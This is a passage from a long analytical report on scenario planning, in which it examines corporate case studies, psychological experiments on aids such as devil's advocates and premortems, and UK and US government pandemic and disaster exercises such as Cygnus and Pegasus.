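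The researchers sorted only 84 of the 576 quotations from ABC Co. They asked two research assistants to look for relevant remarks they had missed, but not to sort the remarks independently, so the study, unlike the one of the railroads' letters, has no measure of how often two people would agree. The researchers also knew how both exercises had ended. They did print all 84 quotations, so readers can check the sorting.

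#### Vigilant or unconflicted?

Wright and colleagues describe ABC Co's response as vigilant, but they also call the outcome an unconflicted change of strategy. In conflict theory these are different responses, because an unconflicted change involves little searching.

Both descriptions could be true at different times. The workshops may have created a dilemma, and the managers may then have searched carefully for a way out and found an option that looked safe enough to adopt without much distress. Their comments during the workshops support this, since they went from planning to bottle more whisky to calling their prospects daunting.

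This account suggests a different lesson from the case, that managers can respond well to a dilemma if they find a promising solution within a few weeks of discovering it. The interviews can't test this because they took place before the workshops began. Researchers would have to interview the managers again halfway through the workshops, when they had seen the threat but not yet found an answer.

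The interviews also don't show whether the managers had the beliefs that conflict theory requires for vigilance. The researchers identified no remarks at either company suggesting that there was or wasn't enough time to search. The managers at ABC Co expressed hope, but much of it was about their existing strategy of bottling more whisky for more customers.

Wright and colleagues acknowledge that the two companies also differed in ways they did not study, such as leadership, competence and power over their markets. The results might not need a psychological explanation, because ABC Co's managers found an option that looked workable and Beta Co's did not.

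In the Alpha-a case, O'Keefe and Wright were unsure even afterwards whether they could have predicted the directors' withdrawal. They recognised the range of views in the interviews as a possible warning only in hindsight. The case gives some reason to doubt that interviews can show in advance whether an exercise will succeed.

### Shell and the oil crisis

Shell has a reputation for foreseeing the 1973 oil crisis, but Pierre Wack, who led its scenario work through the 1970s, gives a more modest account. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) explains that Shell's long-range studies had already concluded that oil would become scarce and that Middle Eastern producers would limit their output before it could meet the expected demand. The planners' first oil-price scenarios reached senior executives by mid-1971, according to Salzburg Global. Shell then brought in Wack to try to interest them.

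His team's first attempt failed. The team presented four scenarios to top management: one based on Shell's existing plan, one in which governments of oil-producing countries tripled their tax take, one with half the expected economic growth, and one in which coal and nuclear power displaced oil. The scenarios were plausible and consistent, but they gave the managers nothing to act on.

Wack did not think the managers were afraid of uncertainty, since they regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploring for oil. But when they considered a well, they had geological theories and earlier discoveries to guide them, whereas the scenarios only listed things that might happen.

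The planners therefore tried to work out which developments were already inevitable. Wack compares this to heavy rain in the upper basin of the Ganges, which will reach towns downstream on predictable days. The planners studied each oil-producing country's interests. They expected Iran's reserves to start falling within about five years, which would give its government a reason to raise prices instead of pumping more oil. A manager could dispute a particular step in that argument, which was impossible with a bare list of futures.

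It is harder to establish what Shell did differently as a result. In an anniversary book, Shell (2013) claims that its decision-makers were "mentally prepared" for the crisis because they had already imagined it, but it is unclear whether this changed what the company spent or built. The introduction to Wack's article gives a more concrete example from 1981. After the Iran–Iraq war began, other oil companies built up reserves, while Shell sold its surplus before prices collapsed. That decision had a measurable result, though a single good sale could have been luck.

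These accounts come from Shell and from the man who ran the programme, so both had reasons to think well of it. According to strategy+business, Shell, like most companies that create scenarios, found it difficult to turn them into effective decisions. Harvard Business Review (2013) says that Shell's method was never really about predicting the future. If so, foreseeing the crisis would not show that the method worked. The best evidence would be decisions that Shell made before 1973 and that competitors with similar information did not make.

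*Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of public reports by 24 major Australian companies on their climate scenarios. Most gave little detail about how the scenarios had informed their strategy, and only some showed concrete changes in investment, business model or risk management. Many companies treated the exercise as a formality. They may have made changes that they did not report, but a company that runs scenarios to satisfy a disclosure rule has less reason to question its strategy than one that wants to learn from them.

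### Looking too far ahead

Managers can also become so interested in the distant future that they neglect the present. MacKay and colleagues (2012), in *Scenario Planning, Strategic Practice and Top Management Team Hyperopia*, call this hyperopia, or long-sightedness. They spent 18 months with a defence contractor they call Defenserve, at a British engineering site with about 1,200 employees.

The company's contracts typically lasted 10 to 15 years, so it had good reason to look ahead. Its top managers used scenarios extensively and had clear ideas about what the company should look like 5 to 50 years later. They knew much less about what was happening on the site. More than 80% of their strategic initiatives over the previous decade had failed, and staffing costs were an estimated 25% over budget. When the government cut defence spending in 2010, the managers looked for new long-term business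 without closely examining how the cuts would affect their existing work.

MacKay and colleagues compare Defenserve with British Aluminium, whose directors had close ties to government and expected government support to continue. In the 1960s the company agreed to build a smelter in Scotland that depended on cheap electricity from a new nuclear power station. The company relied on a "gentleman's agreement" about the price. The power station opened late, electricity costs crippled the smelter, and it closed after ten years.

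The British Aluminium case shows the danger of trusting an optimistic forecast, but it is weak evidence against scenario planning because nobody there seems to have used formal scenarios. In a good exercise, managers would have considered what would happen if the power station opened late. MacKay and colleagues leave open whether scenario planning made Defenserve's managers long-sighted or appealed to them because they already were. Autocratic managers who rarely spoke to their staff might have run the site badly in any case.

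Still, the Defenserve case suggests that a scenario exercise could be a way to procrastinate. Discussing what the company might look like in 2050 feels responsible and can be enjoyable, and it lets everybody put off an unpleasant decision about next year's budget. A facilitator can guard against this by asking what each scenario would require the company to do in the next few months.

### When an exercise is likely to help

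So few cases can't prove what makes an exercise succeed, but they suggest four conditions.

The team needs a workable alternative, which ABC Co's managers found and Beta Co's did not. At Alpha-a, the scenarios showed that several options were better than expansion, but this made no difference because the people who could have chosen them had left the exercise.

The leader also has to be willing to change course. ABC Co's managing director welcomed new ideas during the workshops, according to Burt and Nair. Alpha-a's chief executive held to the expansion even though every other director interviewed had doubts. A facilitator could ask the chief executive early on what evidence would change the plan. If the answer is "nothing", the workshops are unlikely to help. The question put to the team also matters, because Alpha-a's directors were supposed to discuss only how much to expand, and anyone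 who doubted the expansion itself first had to challenge the terms of the exercise.

People with the power to act need to take part, or at least be ready to listen. Chermack and colleagues recount that a planning team from outside the leadership of NASA's Johnson Space Center developed three futures for the centre, which the leaders rejected at a retreat in 2006. Many of the leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. In one of the futures, the centre linked NASA with companies and foreign partners. That idea later gained support, and the centre formed alliances and partnerships with industry. The team's lack of authority therefore delayed the idea but did not stop it, and such a delay is acceptable only when the threat is not urgent.

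Timing is the hardest condition to apply. Wright and colleagues think the best time for an exercise is after managers recognise a serious threat but before they start to avoid it. They admit that little is known about how long this gap lasts, or whether it exists at all. They also report that ABC Co's managers had not recognised a dilemma when the exercise began, so the case is not an example of this timing. It gives more support to holding exercises routinely, while a company is doing well and nobody is frightened.

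A facilitator who accepted only relaxed teams would turn away companies like Beta Co, which need help most. Conflict theory suggests that a frightened team should instead look for at least one promising alternative before building scenarios in which the present strategy fails. Beta Co's managers concluded that their main product was doomed before they had found anything to replace it.

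## Experiments on scenario planning and other aids to rethinking

ABC Co changed its strategy after a scenario exercise, but nobody knows what it would have done without one. Experimenters can address this by giving the exercise to some people and not others, but they usually do so in a game or questionnaire where little is at stake.

### Leaving a strategy that used to work

*The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that Pino Audia and colleagues published in 2000. Two groups did the same task, but one saw figures showing that the organisation had done well and the other saw figures showing that it had done badly. People who saw the good results were less likely to see that a radical change in their surroundings called for a new strategy.

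Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, tested whether scenarios help people abandon a strategy that has served them well. Participants played several rounds of a business simulation in which they had to make such a change to succeed. Some did a *multiple scenario analysis*, in which they imagined different ways their industry might develop. This made them more likely to switch to the winning strategy.

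Players who did the exercise were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and this belief appears to have made them more likely to switch. A director of the parking-meter company might accept that meters are in trouble but do nothing until she can picture the company making money from software. This explanation fits conflict theory's claim that people face a problem when they have some hope of a better option. However, the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the exercise's effect, because experimenters can decide who does an exercise but not who believes in a new strategy afterwards.

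The exercise helped players less if they had been very successful with the old strategy. This is a problem for scenario planners because a long run of success is a common reason for inertia. The Rock Island railroad, for example, was highly profitable before its decline and might have gained little from a single workshop.

The game also rewarded switching strategies, so any exercise that made players more inclined to switch would have improved their results, whether or not it made them think more carefully. Real managers who receive a warning don't know whether they should switch. A fairer test would therefore include a second version of the game in which the old strategy remained the best one. If scenarios led players to abandon it there too, the exercise would be encouraging change rather than good judgement.

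### Experts judging real investments

For *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies that had to choose investments in roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. The experts who took part included owners of haulage firms, transport executives and government planners, and the agencies intended to use their advice.

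A few days before each workshop, the experts answered a questionnaire about which investments the agency should make and how sure they were. The researchers assigned each expert at random to one of three or four scenarios, keeping a similar mix of organisations in each group. Each group discussed its scenario, voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it, and answered the questionnaire again. After lunch the groups compared their results, and everyone answered the questionnaire a third time.

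At the workshop for an ocean port, 71% of judgements changed after the experts had considered one scenario. Some experts reversed their advice, while others only became more or less sure of it. The changes tended to follow the scenario. When a group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of the changed judgements moved in the investment's favour, and when it had found the investment wasteful, 69% moved against it.

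Planners use several scenarios because a team that studies only one future, even an unlikely one, may come to favour strategies that suit that future.

Considering all the scenarios did not make the experts more or less confident overall. At the port, their average confidence was 81% both before and after. Earlier experiments with students produced conflicting results. Paul Schoemaker found in 1993 that business students gave wider ranges for their forecasts after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less sure. But Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek found in 1996 that psychology students became more confident.

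Experts changed their judgements less often when they began with complete certainty. At the port, they changed only 37% of such judgements. This is partly because someone who is already certain can't become more so. Phadnis and colleagues also suggest that such people may discount a scenario that conflicts with the future they expect. If so, a workshop will have least effect on a leader as committed as Alpha-a's chief executive.

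#### Flexibility or delay

Before and after a workshop, 27 experts at a federal agency chose among four ways of investing in each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as border crossings and ports. The options ranged from carrying out specific projects, which was the least flexible, to setting aside money for that kind of infrastructure, which was the most flexible. The share of recommendations for the least flexible option fell from 65% before the workshop to 50% after it, while the share for the two most flexible options rose from 20% to 34%.

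Flexibility is useful when the future is uncertain. But setting money aside and deciding later can also be a way to procrastinate, unless the agency says in advance what would lead it to build.

#### How much the workshops changed

The workshops had no control group because the agencies wanted advice from everyone. People who answer the same questions twice, a few days apart, change some answers even without a workshop, so the 71% figure probably overstates the workshops' effect.

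The link between the scenarios and the direction of change is harder to dismiss, because the researchers assigned the scenarios at random. But the experts' votes determined which investments counted as useful or wasteful. If a persuasive colleague turned a group against a rail line, its members would have voted against the line and also rated it lower in the questionnaire. The discussion may have changed the experts' views as much as the scenario did.

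The experts also weren't accountable for their recommendations. A port manager who had publicly promised a new terminal would have had more to lose by changing her mind.

### Scenarios compared with forecasts

Managers who don't use scenarios usually rely on forecasts, so the two are worth comparing. Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several goals and a very uncertain future. Everyone used a computer tool that encouraged them to explore many strategies. The tool described the uncertainty to some people through scenarios and to others through forecasts. The forecasts gave best-estimate probabilities, according to Columbia University's description of the project behind the experiment, also titled *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*.

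Both groups explored the strategies in similar ways, but the people who saw scenarios were more likely to pick a robust strategy, one that does well across the possible futures. Gong and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the attention these people paid to the worst cases.

This is some of the best evidence for scenarios, because they were compared with another serious decision aid. It also suggests that scenarios can affect a decision without widening the search for options. A board that has already listed its options may still benefit from asking how each would do if things went badly.

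A robust strategy isn't always the better choice, though. Suppose a large fishing quota earns £100 million if fish stay plentiful and nothing if stocks collapse, while a small quota earns £60 million either way. The small quota is robust, but if the chance of collapse is 10%, the large quota earns £90 million on average. The small quota earns more on average only when the chance of collapse is above 40%.

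People who choose the small quota may still be right if they distrust the 10% estimate or couldn't survive a year without income. Both conditions often apply to warnings about a new technology, since nobody can calculate the odds and the loss could end the company. When the odds are well known and the loss is affordable, closer attention to the worst case could make decisions worse.

### Asking for surprises

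Scenario teams commonly set the range for each uncertain force by naming its two most extreme plausible outcomes. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (2025), Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues suspected that the word "plausible" keeps people from naming more extreme outcomes, because people judge plausibility by what has happened before.

The researchers recruited 264 people with degrees through an online platform and showed them diagrams of the forces behind two figures, monthly Covid-19 deaths in England and the typical price of a British house. Everyone saw the current figures (2,989 deaths and £264,244). Participants then gave a high and a low value for a date some months ahead. The researchers asked some people for "surprising" values, some for "plausible" values and some for "probable" ones.

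The table shows the average gap between the high and low values, calculated from the published results assuming equal group sizes.

| Word in the question | House price | Monthly Covid-19 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising | about £193,000 | about 25,000 |
| Plausible | about £91,000 | about 7,400 |
| Probable | about £76,000 | about 5,100 |

The word "surprising" roughly doubled the range for house prices. The result for Covid-19 deaths is less certain because a few people gave enormous numbers. For deaths, the difference between "surprising" and "plausible" is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility of an effect in the opposite direction.

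Participants gave similar answers for "plausible" and "probable", and the small difference for house prices depends on the same lenient test. They seem to have treated the two words as nearly the same, although scenario planners often claim that thinking about what is plausible frees people from thinking about what is likely.

It isn't very surprising that people asked for surprising numbers give more extreme ones. A wider range also isn't necessarily better, since somebody could widen it by guessing wildly. But the experiment does show that a facilitator who wants managers to consider extreme outcomes should ask for them directly. This only requires changing one word, and the team can discard implausible answers later.

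### How a briefing shapes the scenarios

Facilitators usually brief participants on the organisation before a workshop. Crawford (2021), in *A Scientific Exploration of Scenario Planning, Thinking, and Cognitive Biases*, tested whether the tone of that briefing affects the scenarios people build.

Crawford wrote pairs of briefings about a university, a zoo and a confectionery company. The briefings in each pair had the same structure, but one described serious threats from outside and the other mild ones. After reading one briefing, people did part of a scenario exercise. Some listed outside forces that might affect the organisation, while others drew links between such forces. For the zoo, for instance, air fares and exchange rates might affect tourism, which might affect ticket prices.

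The briefings affected how many forces people listed and which ones they focused on. People who read the high-threat version also explored fewer causal links between forces. This resembles the narrowing that threat rigidity theory predicts, but Crawford had no neutral briefing for comparison, so the low-threat version may instead have broadened people's thinking.

The effect on causal links faded when people worked with a mixture of forces, half listed by readers of the high-threat briefing and half by readers of the low-threat one. Facilitators could copy this by giving each version to half the team and then pooling their lists. Some of the groups were too small to analyse, so the mixture may not have removed the bias completely.

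The briefings had no detectable effect on how people rated the forces' impact or predictability. One of these comparisons involved only 34 people, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

In a later conference talk, *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning*, Crawford (2023) argued that every scenario workshop is open to influences of this kind. That may be true, but experiments with deliberately slanted briefings can't establish it for every workshop. In *Biased Foresight*, Crawford (2024) added that slanted information can change what people think an organisation should do, and raised the possibility that facilitators could use this to nudge a team.

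The same possibility makes workshops easier to misuse. A chief executive who wants to keep the current strategy could choose a reassuring briefing, and the team might then produce reassuring scenarios in good faith. It would be sensible to let someone who doubts the strategy write part of the briefing.

These experiments come closest to testing scenario planning under threat, but people who don't work at a zoo are unlikely to feel frightened when they read that it is in trouble.

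### Cheaper aids

Psychologists have also tested some simpler techniques that a board could fit into an ordinary meeting.

#### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

A *devil's advocate* is someone a group appoints to argue against its preferred option. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey compared this role with real disagreement in an experiment with 201 employees and managers, who worked in groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option beforehand, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate.

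Groups often look for information that supports what they already want to do. Real disagreement did more to prevent this than appointing a devil's advocate.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, found a similar result for the solutions people produced. They compared a person who really held a minority view with three kinds of devil's advocate: one who argued against their own known opinion, one who argued for it, and one who kept their opinion hidden. The real dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the devil's advocates.

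In an earlier study by the same research group, a devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of reasons why their original view was right, which resembles bolstering. If this happened on a board, the directors could leave the meeting more attached to their strategy and believing they had tested it.

In a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Charlan Nemeth suggests one reason is that people can't properly argue with someone who is pretending to disagree. A real dissenter responds to their points, can be persuaded or refuse to be, and takes a risk by speaking. Nemeth adds that one person who challenges a unanimous majority, even wrongly, frees others to disagree.

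A devil's advocate may still be better than no dissenter at all, which may be the only alternative when a board's members all agree. In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with unchallenged expert advice.

Many boards have a dissenter, as Alpha-a's did. Such companies need to let dissenters speak without fearing for their jobs, but these experiments didn't test how to do that.

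#### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a *premortem*, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in 2007. The leader announces that the project has been a disaster, and everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until they have heard them all, then look for ways to strengthen the plan.

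The method gives people an excuse to criticise. Someone who normally worries about seeming disloyal can mention a weakness because everyone else has to mention one too.

Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010 by asking 178 people to evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic at a university. The premortem lowered people's confidence in the plan more than asking them for criticisms or for a list of pros and cons did. That is useful if they were overconfident, but the experiment didn't establish whether they were, or whether a premortem leads to better plans.

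Management writers often repeat Klein's claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. The claim comes from experiments that Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. They studied the number and kind of reasons people gave, not whether the reasons were correct. People's answers seemed to depend on whether they treated the event as certain, rather than on whether they looked back on it from an imagined future.

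A board that has received a warning usually needs to examine its present strategy. The parking-meter directors could imagine that it is five years later and the company has closed. Picturing failure offers no hope of a better option, so they could also imagine that the company has survived and explain how. Veinott and colleagues didn't test the two exercises together.

#### Considering the opposite

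People tend to find evidence more convincing when it supports what they already believe. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with strong views on the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one that it doesn't. Students told to be fair and unbiased still preferred the study that agreed with them. The bias disappeared among students told to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

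The parking-meter directors could do this with the consultant's report. If they think interviews with 12 cities are too few to show that meters are finished, they can ask whether they would have accepted 12 if the report had predicted 20 more good years.

The technique also helps experts. In 2000, Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer asked German car experts to value a used car after mentioning either a high or a low price. The experts' valuations moved towards the price they had heard. The effect was much weaker when the researchers also asked them why that price might be wrong.

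Asking people for too many reasons to doubt a conclusion can make them surer of it. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker reported in 2002 that people who tried to list ten ways in which a past event could have turned out differently came to see the actual outcome as more inevitable. They found it hard to list ten, and seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that there were few alternatives. A chair who wants directors to doubt a strategy should therefore ask for two or three good objections rather than a long list.

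The instruction works only if people follow it. The students in Lord and colleagues' experiment had no job or bonus that depended on the death penalty, and no reason to avoid the question. But a director engaged in defensive avoidance may not read the report at all.

### Whether experiments suit scenario planning

Some researchers doubt that experiments are of much use for studying strategy. Derbyshire and colleagues, who favour experiments, set out the objections in their 2023 paper. Henry Mintzberg argued in 1977 that organisations respond as they do because their situations are complex and changing, so a simplified laboratory setting removes what researchers need to study. David Byrne and Gillian Callaghan object more generally to isolating one cause when many interact. A scenario workshop, for example, may work only through a combination of facilitator, group, company and timing.

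Derbyshire and colleagues accept that a workshop can have effects that none of its parts would have alone, but argue that researchers can still learn from testing the parts. Doctors may expect a drug and a social programme to work best together, for instance, but they still test each separately before testing the combination. Case studies can then show how a change unfolded, which experiments do poorly. Audia and colleagues combined methods in this way, studying firms' histories before testing the effect of past success in an experiment.

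Experiments can also rule out explanations. Schoemaker had suggested that scenarios change people's forecasts because a detailed story seems more likely than a vague one, although each added detail makes it less likely. Phadnis and colleagues did not find the pattern this would produce, and neither did Derbyshire and colleagues in a similar experiment. Company case studies could hardly have cast doubt on this idea, because nobody knows what the managers would have predicted without the scenarios.

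The reply rebuts the claim that experiments are useless, but the existing experiments still have serious weaknesses. Derbyshire and colleagues themselves say that no scenario experiment has both sampled participants at random from the population of interest and assigned them to groups at random. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf came closer than most in 2013, when they randomly assigned management students to a full scenario exercise, part of one or none. The exercise made the students less sensitive to how a choice was worded. They also rated their decisions as better, but those ratings don't show that the decisions actually were better.

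Chermack and colleagues also point out that researchers have no agreed standard for good scenarios. It is therefore tempting to measure what is easy to count, such as the width of a forecast or the number of forces listed. In Healey and Hodgkinson's game and Gong and colleagues' simulated fishery, the designers could also say which choices were good. But they had decided how the simulated world worked, and real managers have no one to tell them how theirs works.

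Fear is harder to study because researchers can't ethically persuade a board that its company is about to fail to see how the directors react. They could instead offer workshops to companies that already face a serious warning, and randomly choose which go first and which wait six months. But some of the companies that most need help would refuse to take part, and others might not be able to wait.

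Derbyshire and colleagues propose repeating an experiment on a real scenario exercise in several companies. They would measure its effect on individual participants because, they argue, a firm changes its strategy only when people change their minds. This is a reasonable first step, but it could give misleading results in a company like Alpha-a, where an experimenter who measured only the directors' opinions would have found little left to change.

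## Government exercises whose warnings were later put to the test

Experiments on scenario planning mostly measure opinions, whereas the official records of disaster exercises and their aftermath also cover staffing, budgets and missed deadlines.

### Exercise Cygnus

Exercise Cygnus, held from 18 to 20 October 2016, tested whether the United Kingdom could cope with a flu pandemic close to the worst case in its plans. More than 950 people took part, according to Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), the published text of the exercise's report. They came from 13 government departments, the devolved governments, the health service, eight local emergency-planning groups and six prisons.

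The exercise began in the seventh week of an imaginary pandemic that would affect up to half the population and could cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The government had ordered a vaccine that was not yet available. Participants mostly stayed at their usual workplaces, phoned and emailed one another, and prepared for four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's national crisis centre. Ministers chaired two of them.

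The evaluators listed 22 lessons. They thought the emergency command structure was sound, but found the country's plans, policies and capability "not sufficient to cope" with a severe pandemic. Some organisations had no written plans and relied on staff who remembered the swine flu of 2009. The national strategy, written in 2011, referred to bodies that no longer existed. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that care services could look after them.

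### How the follow-up stalled

Baroness Hallett chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which can compel officials to hand over documents and give evidence. In the inquiry's *Module 1 report*, Hallett (2024) traced what happened to the lessons from government exercises.

In February 2017 a committee of ministers agreed to consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home in a pandemic, to plan for several kinds of pandemic, and to look at more radical ways of controlling the spread. Nobody at the meeting mentioned the main finding, that the country was not ready. The next month, officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to carry out the work, but its plan left out all three ideas.

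The board was due to finish by early 2018. In August 2017 Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency-planning secretariat, warned that the Department of Health had not committed enough resources. In April 2018 two ministers set out another year of work. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while officials worked on Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. The ministers' committee that had asked for the board did not meet after February 2017.

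A progress table from June 2020 listed 14 of the 22 lessons as incomplete, so the government had probably carried out no more than eight before Covid-19 arrived. Officials had drafted a flu bill and done some of the work on managing large numbers of deaths. They had also reviewed their standby research contracts, including one for surveying the public during a pandemic, according to an exhibit from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). They had not finished planning for extra capacity in health and social care or updated the 2011 strategy.

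Ministers described the same record more favourably, telling Parliament in October 2020 that the government had accepted all 22 recommendations and acted on each (Parallel Parliament, 2020). Both accounts can be true, because a department has acted on a recommendation as soon as it starts work. Anyone checking an organisation's response to a warning should therefore ask how many changes it has finished.

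Finishing all 22 would still have left large gaps. Cygnus did not test whether the country could stop a virus from spreading, and Hallett found that no British exercise before Covid-19 had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns.

Hallett gives four causes for the inaction: limited resources that officials kept moving to newer problems, a bureaucracy that produced documents instead of capacity, the loss of knowledge as staff changed jobs, and possibly a lack of outside scrutiny.

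### Avoidance or overload

In conflict theory, defensive avoidance happens when people see risk in every option and have lost hope of finding a better one. Few of the delays after Cygnus clearly fit that description.

Yellowhammer doesn't explain the earliest delays, although moving staff to a competing emergency with a fixed date was understandable. Hammond warned about resources in August 2017, more than a year before she told the board, in November 2018, that no-deal planning had grown sharply over the previous few months. Hallett concludes that the work would have been late even without Yellowhammer. A shortage of staff and money explains the early delays better, but departments have some choice about where they put their staff, so a "lack of resource" may also mean that nobody senior cared enough.

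Exercise Alice, held in February 2016, rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a deadly disease caused by a coronavirus. Participants agreed 12 actions, including writing a briefing on South Korea's recent outbreak and comparing quarantine with voluntary isolation. The Department of Health was responsible for assigning the actions but never did. Unclear ownership explains this better than buck-passing in the usual sense, because the department didn't hand the work to anybody else.

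The Welsh government came closer to buck-passing. Its officials appear to have decided to do nothing until the UK board updated the 2011 strategy. It was reasonable to wait a few months for a document that Welsh plans would have to match. But the update never came, and there is no sign that they set a date after which they would go ahead without it.

The ministers' committee looks most like a case of procrastination, since it agreed to study radical measures and then stopped meeting. But Matt Hancock's evidence to the Inquiry suggests another possible explanation. Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, said he found the existence of the board reassuring because there was "a resourced structure to make it happen". The board had not done most of its work, but if he was sincere, he saw no serious risk in carrying on and so never faced a dilemma.

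Officials' hope of finding a solution may also have affected how they prepared. Hallett heard that officials in East Asia believed they could halt a virus with the right infrastructure, and South Korea built up testing and isolation capacity after its MERS outbreak. British officials paused their work on East Asian quarantine methods. This fits conflict theory's prediction that people look harder for a solution when they think one exists. However, South Korea had just been through a real outbreak, which may explain both the belief and the spending. British planners were thinking mainly about flu, and may have honestly judged on technical grounds that they couldn't contain it.

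Fear of alarming the public seems to have affected what the government published. PoliticsHome's *Ministers were warned NHS would be stretched to 'breaking point' by pandemic* quotes an anonymous former government source as saying there was reluctance to release the findings because they "would terrify people". This is one person's account, and hiding a report from the public is different from refusing to think about it. But secrecy did make delay easier. The Local Government Association, whose members run social care, obtained the Cygnus report only in 2020, after another organisation went to court.

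### Hurricane Pam and Crimson Contagion

In July 2004, emergency officials met in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, to plan for an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, the slow-moving storm pushed water over the levees and flooded New Orleans. The planners' model predicted more than 60,000 deaths. The officials began writing plans for rescue, shelter and medical care, and continued in later workshops.

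Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, 13 months after the Hurricane Pam exercise, when the plans begun there were still unfinished. *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), the report of a US House of Representatives committee, concluded that officials had not fully implemented the exercise's lessons. Michael Brown, who had led the federal emergency agency FEMA, blamed a lack of money for the follow-up. Responders did use parts of the draft plans. The record fits slow, underfunded work better than avoidance, since officials were still holding workshops in the summer of 2005.

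The US health department ran the Crimson Contagion exercise with 12 states and many other organisations between January and August 2019. In the scenario, a new flu virus spread from China, made 110 million Americans ill and killed 586,000. A draft report from October 2019, which the *New York Times* published in March 2020, described too little money, shortages of protective equipment and ventilators, and confusion over which federal agency was in charge.

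All three problems appeared during Covid-19. In March 2020, after the emergency had begun, FEMA took over coordination of the federal response from the health department. The first cases in Wuhan had come to light less than three months after the draft report, which was enough time for officials to settle who was in charge but hardly enough to build new mask factories. Crimson Contagion is good evidence that an exercise can find real weaknesses, but officials had too little time afterwards for it to show much about how governments respond to one.

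### Exercise Pegasus

The United Kingdom held its next big pandemic exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025. Participants responded to a new enterovirus from a fictional island. According to Parallel Parliament (2025), the first three phases covered the virus's emergence (18 September), its containment (9 October) and the effort to limit its effects (30 October). A minister told the House of Lords that each phase involved 6,000 professionals (Westminster Brief, *Exercise Pegasus 2025*). The government planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for summer 2026.

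Hallett had recommended that governments publish a report within three months of an exercise and, within six months, an action plan setting out which body will do what. The government promised the full Pegasus report for winter 2026, about a year after the October phase but close to the three-month deadline if that is counted from the recovery phase. Dalton (2025), a health minister, told Parliament in *Disease Control* that the report would cover every phase and appear "in due course".

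The government did publish some early findings in March 2026, in a pandemic strategy that runs to 2030. For most actions, its plan for England names the responsible department and gives an indicative date (UK Government, 2026). The table compares some of the problems found in the two exercises.

| Problem | Cygnus (2016) | Pegasus (2025) | Next step in the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what | No overview of response plans | Roles needed to be clearer, particularly for local bodies | New guidance for local responders in 2027–28 |
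| Social care | Doubts that it could take patients moved out of hospitals | Infection-control guidance unclear | Hospital discharge plan by March 2027; social care action plan in 2027–28 |
| Fitting protective masks | Scotland's follow-up work unfinished when Covid-19 arrived | Gaps in the capacity to do it | "Explore" improvements in 2027–28 |
| Emergency laws | New powers might be needed | Preparatory work on powers proved valuable | Draft bill by March 2027 |

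The exercises used different diseases and tested different stages of a pandemic, so people may have worked on a problem even if it appeared again in a later exercise. Still, the social care plan is due more than ten years after Cygnus. The Cygnus evaluators also wanted a single document explaining how organisations would work together in a pandemic, and the Cabinet Office produced a new one for central government in 2025.

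The public can now see what the government has promised and by when, which makes follow-up easier to check. The government has also promised to hold one major exercise a year and publish the findings. It is too early to know whether officials will complete more of the work. One peer told the Lords that local emergency-planning groups understood their roles better after Pegasus but lacked the money to keep the staff they had trained for it. The minister could only express hope that an answer on funding would follow.

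### Whether exercises improve later performance

Elena Skryabina and colleagues reviewed research on health emergency exercises in 2017. They found that taking part tends to improve people's knowledge and confidence and helps organisations find gaps in their plans. They found much less evidence on whether organisations then closed those gaps or did better in a real emergency. Hallett judged Britain more harshly, concluding that the reports from its exercises produced no material improvement in preparedness.

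Researchers could compare organisations that took part in an exercise with others that did not. For example, eight of the 42 local emergency-planning groups in Hallett's count joined Cygnus, and researchers could check whether those eight coped better with Covid-19 than the rest. But six of the eight had rehearsed their flu plans in the two years or so before Cygnus, which suggests they were already keener than most.

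The quality of the exercise also matters. In the UK Resilience Academy's *Wargaming in a Resilience Context*, Rob Grayston argues that too many exercises follow a script that nobody wants to challenge, and recommends modelling the real consequences of decisions and real limits on resources. During the Lords debate on Pegasus, another peer pointed out that it took place on separate days, weeks apart, whereas people responding to a real pandemic would get no such breaks.

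#### The exercises people remember

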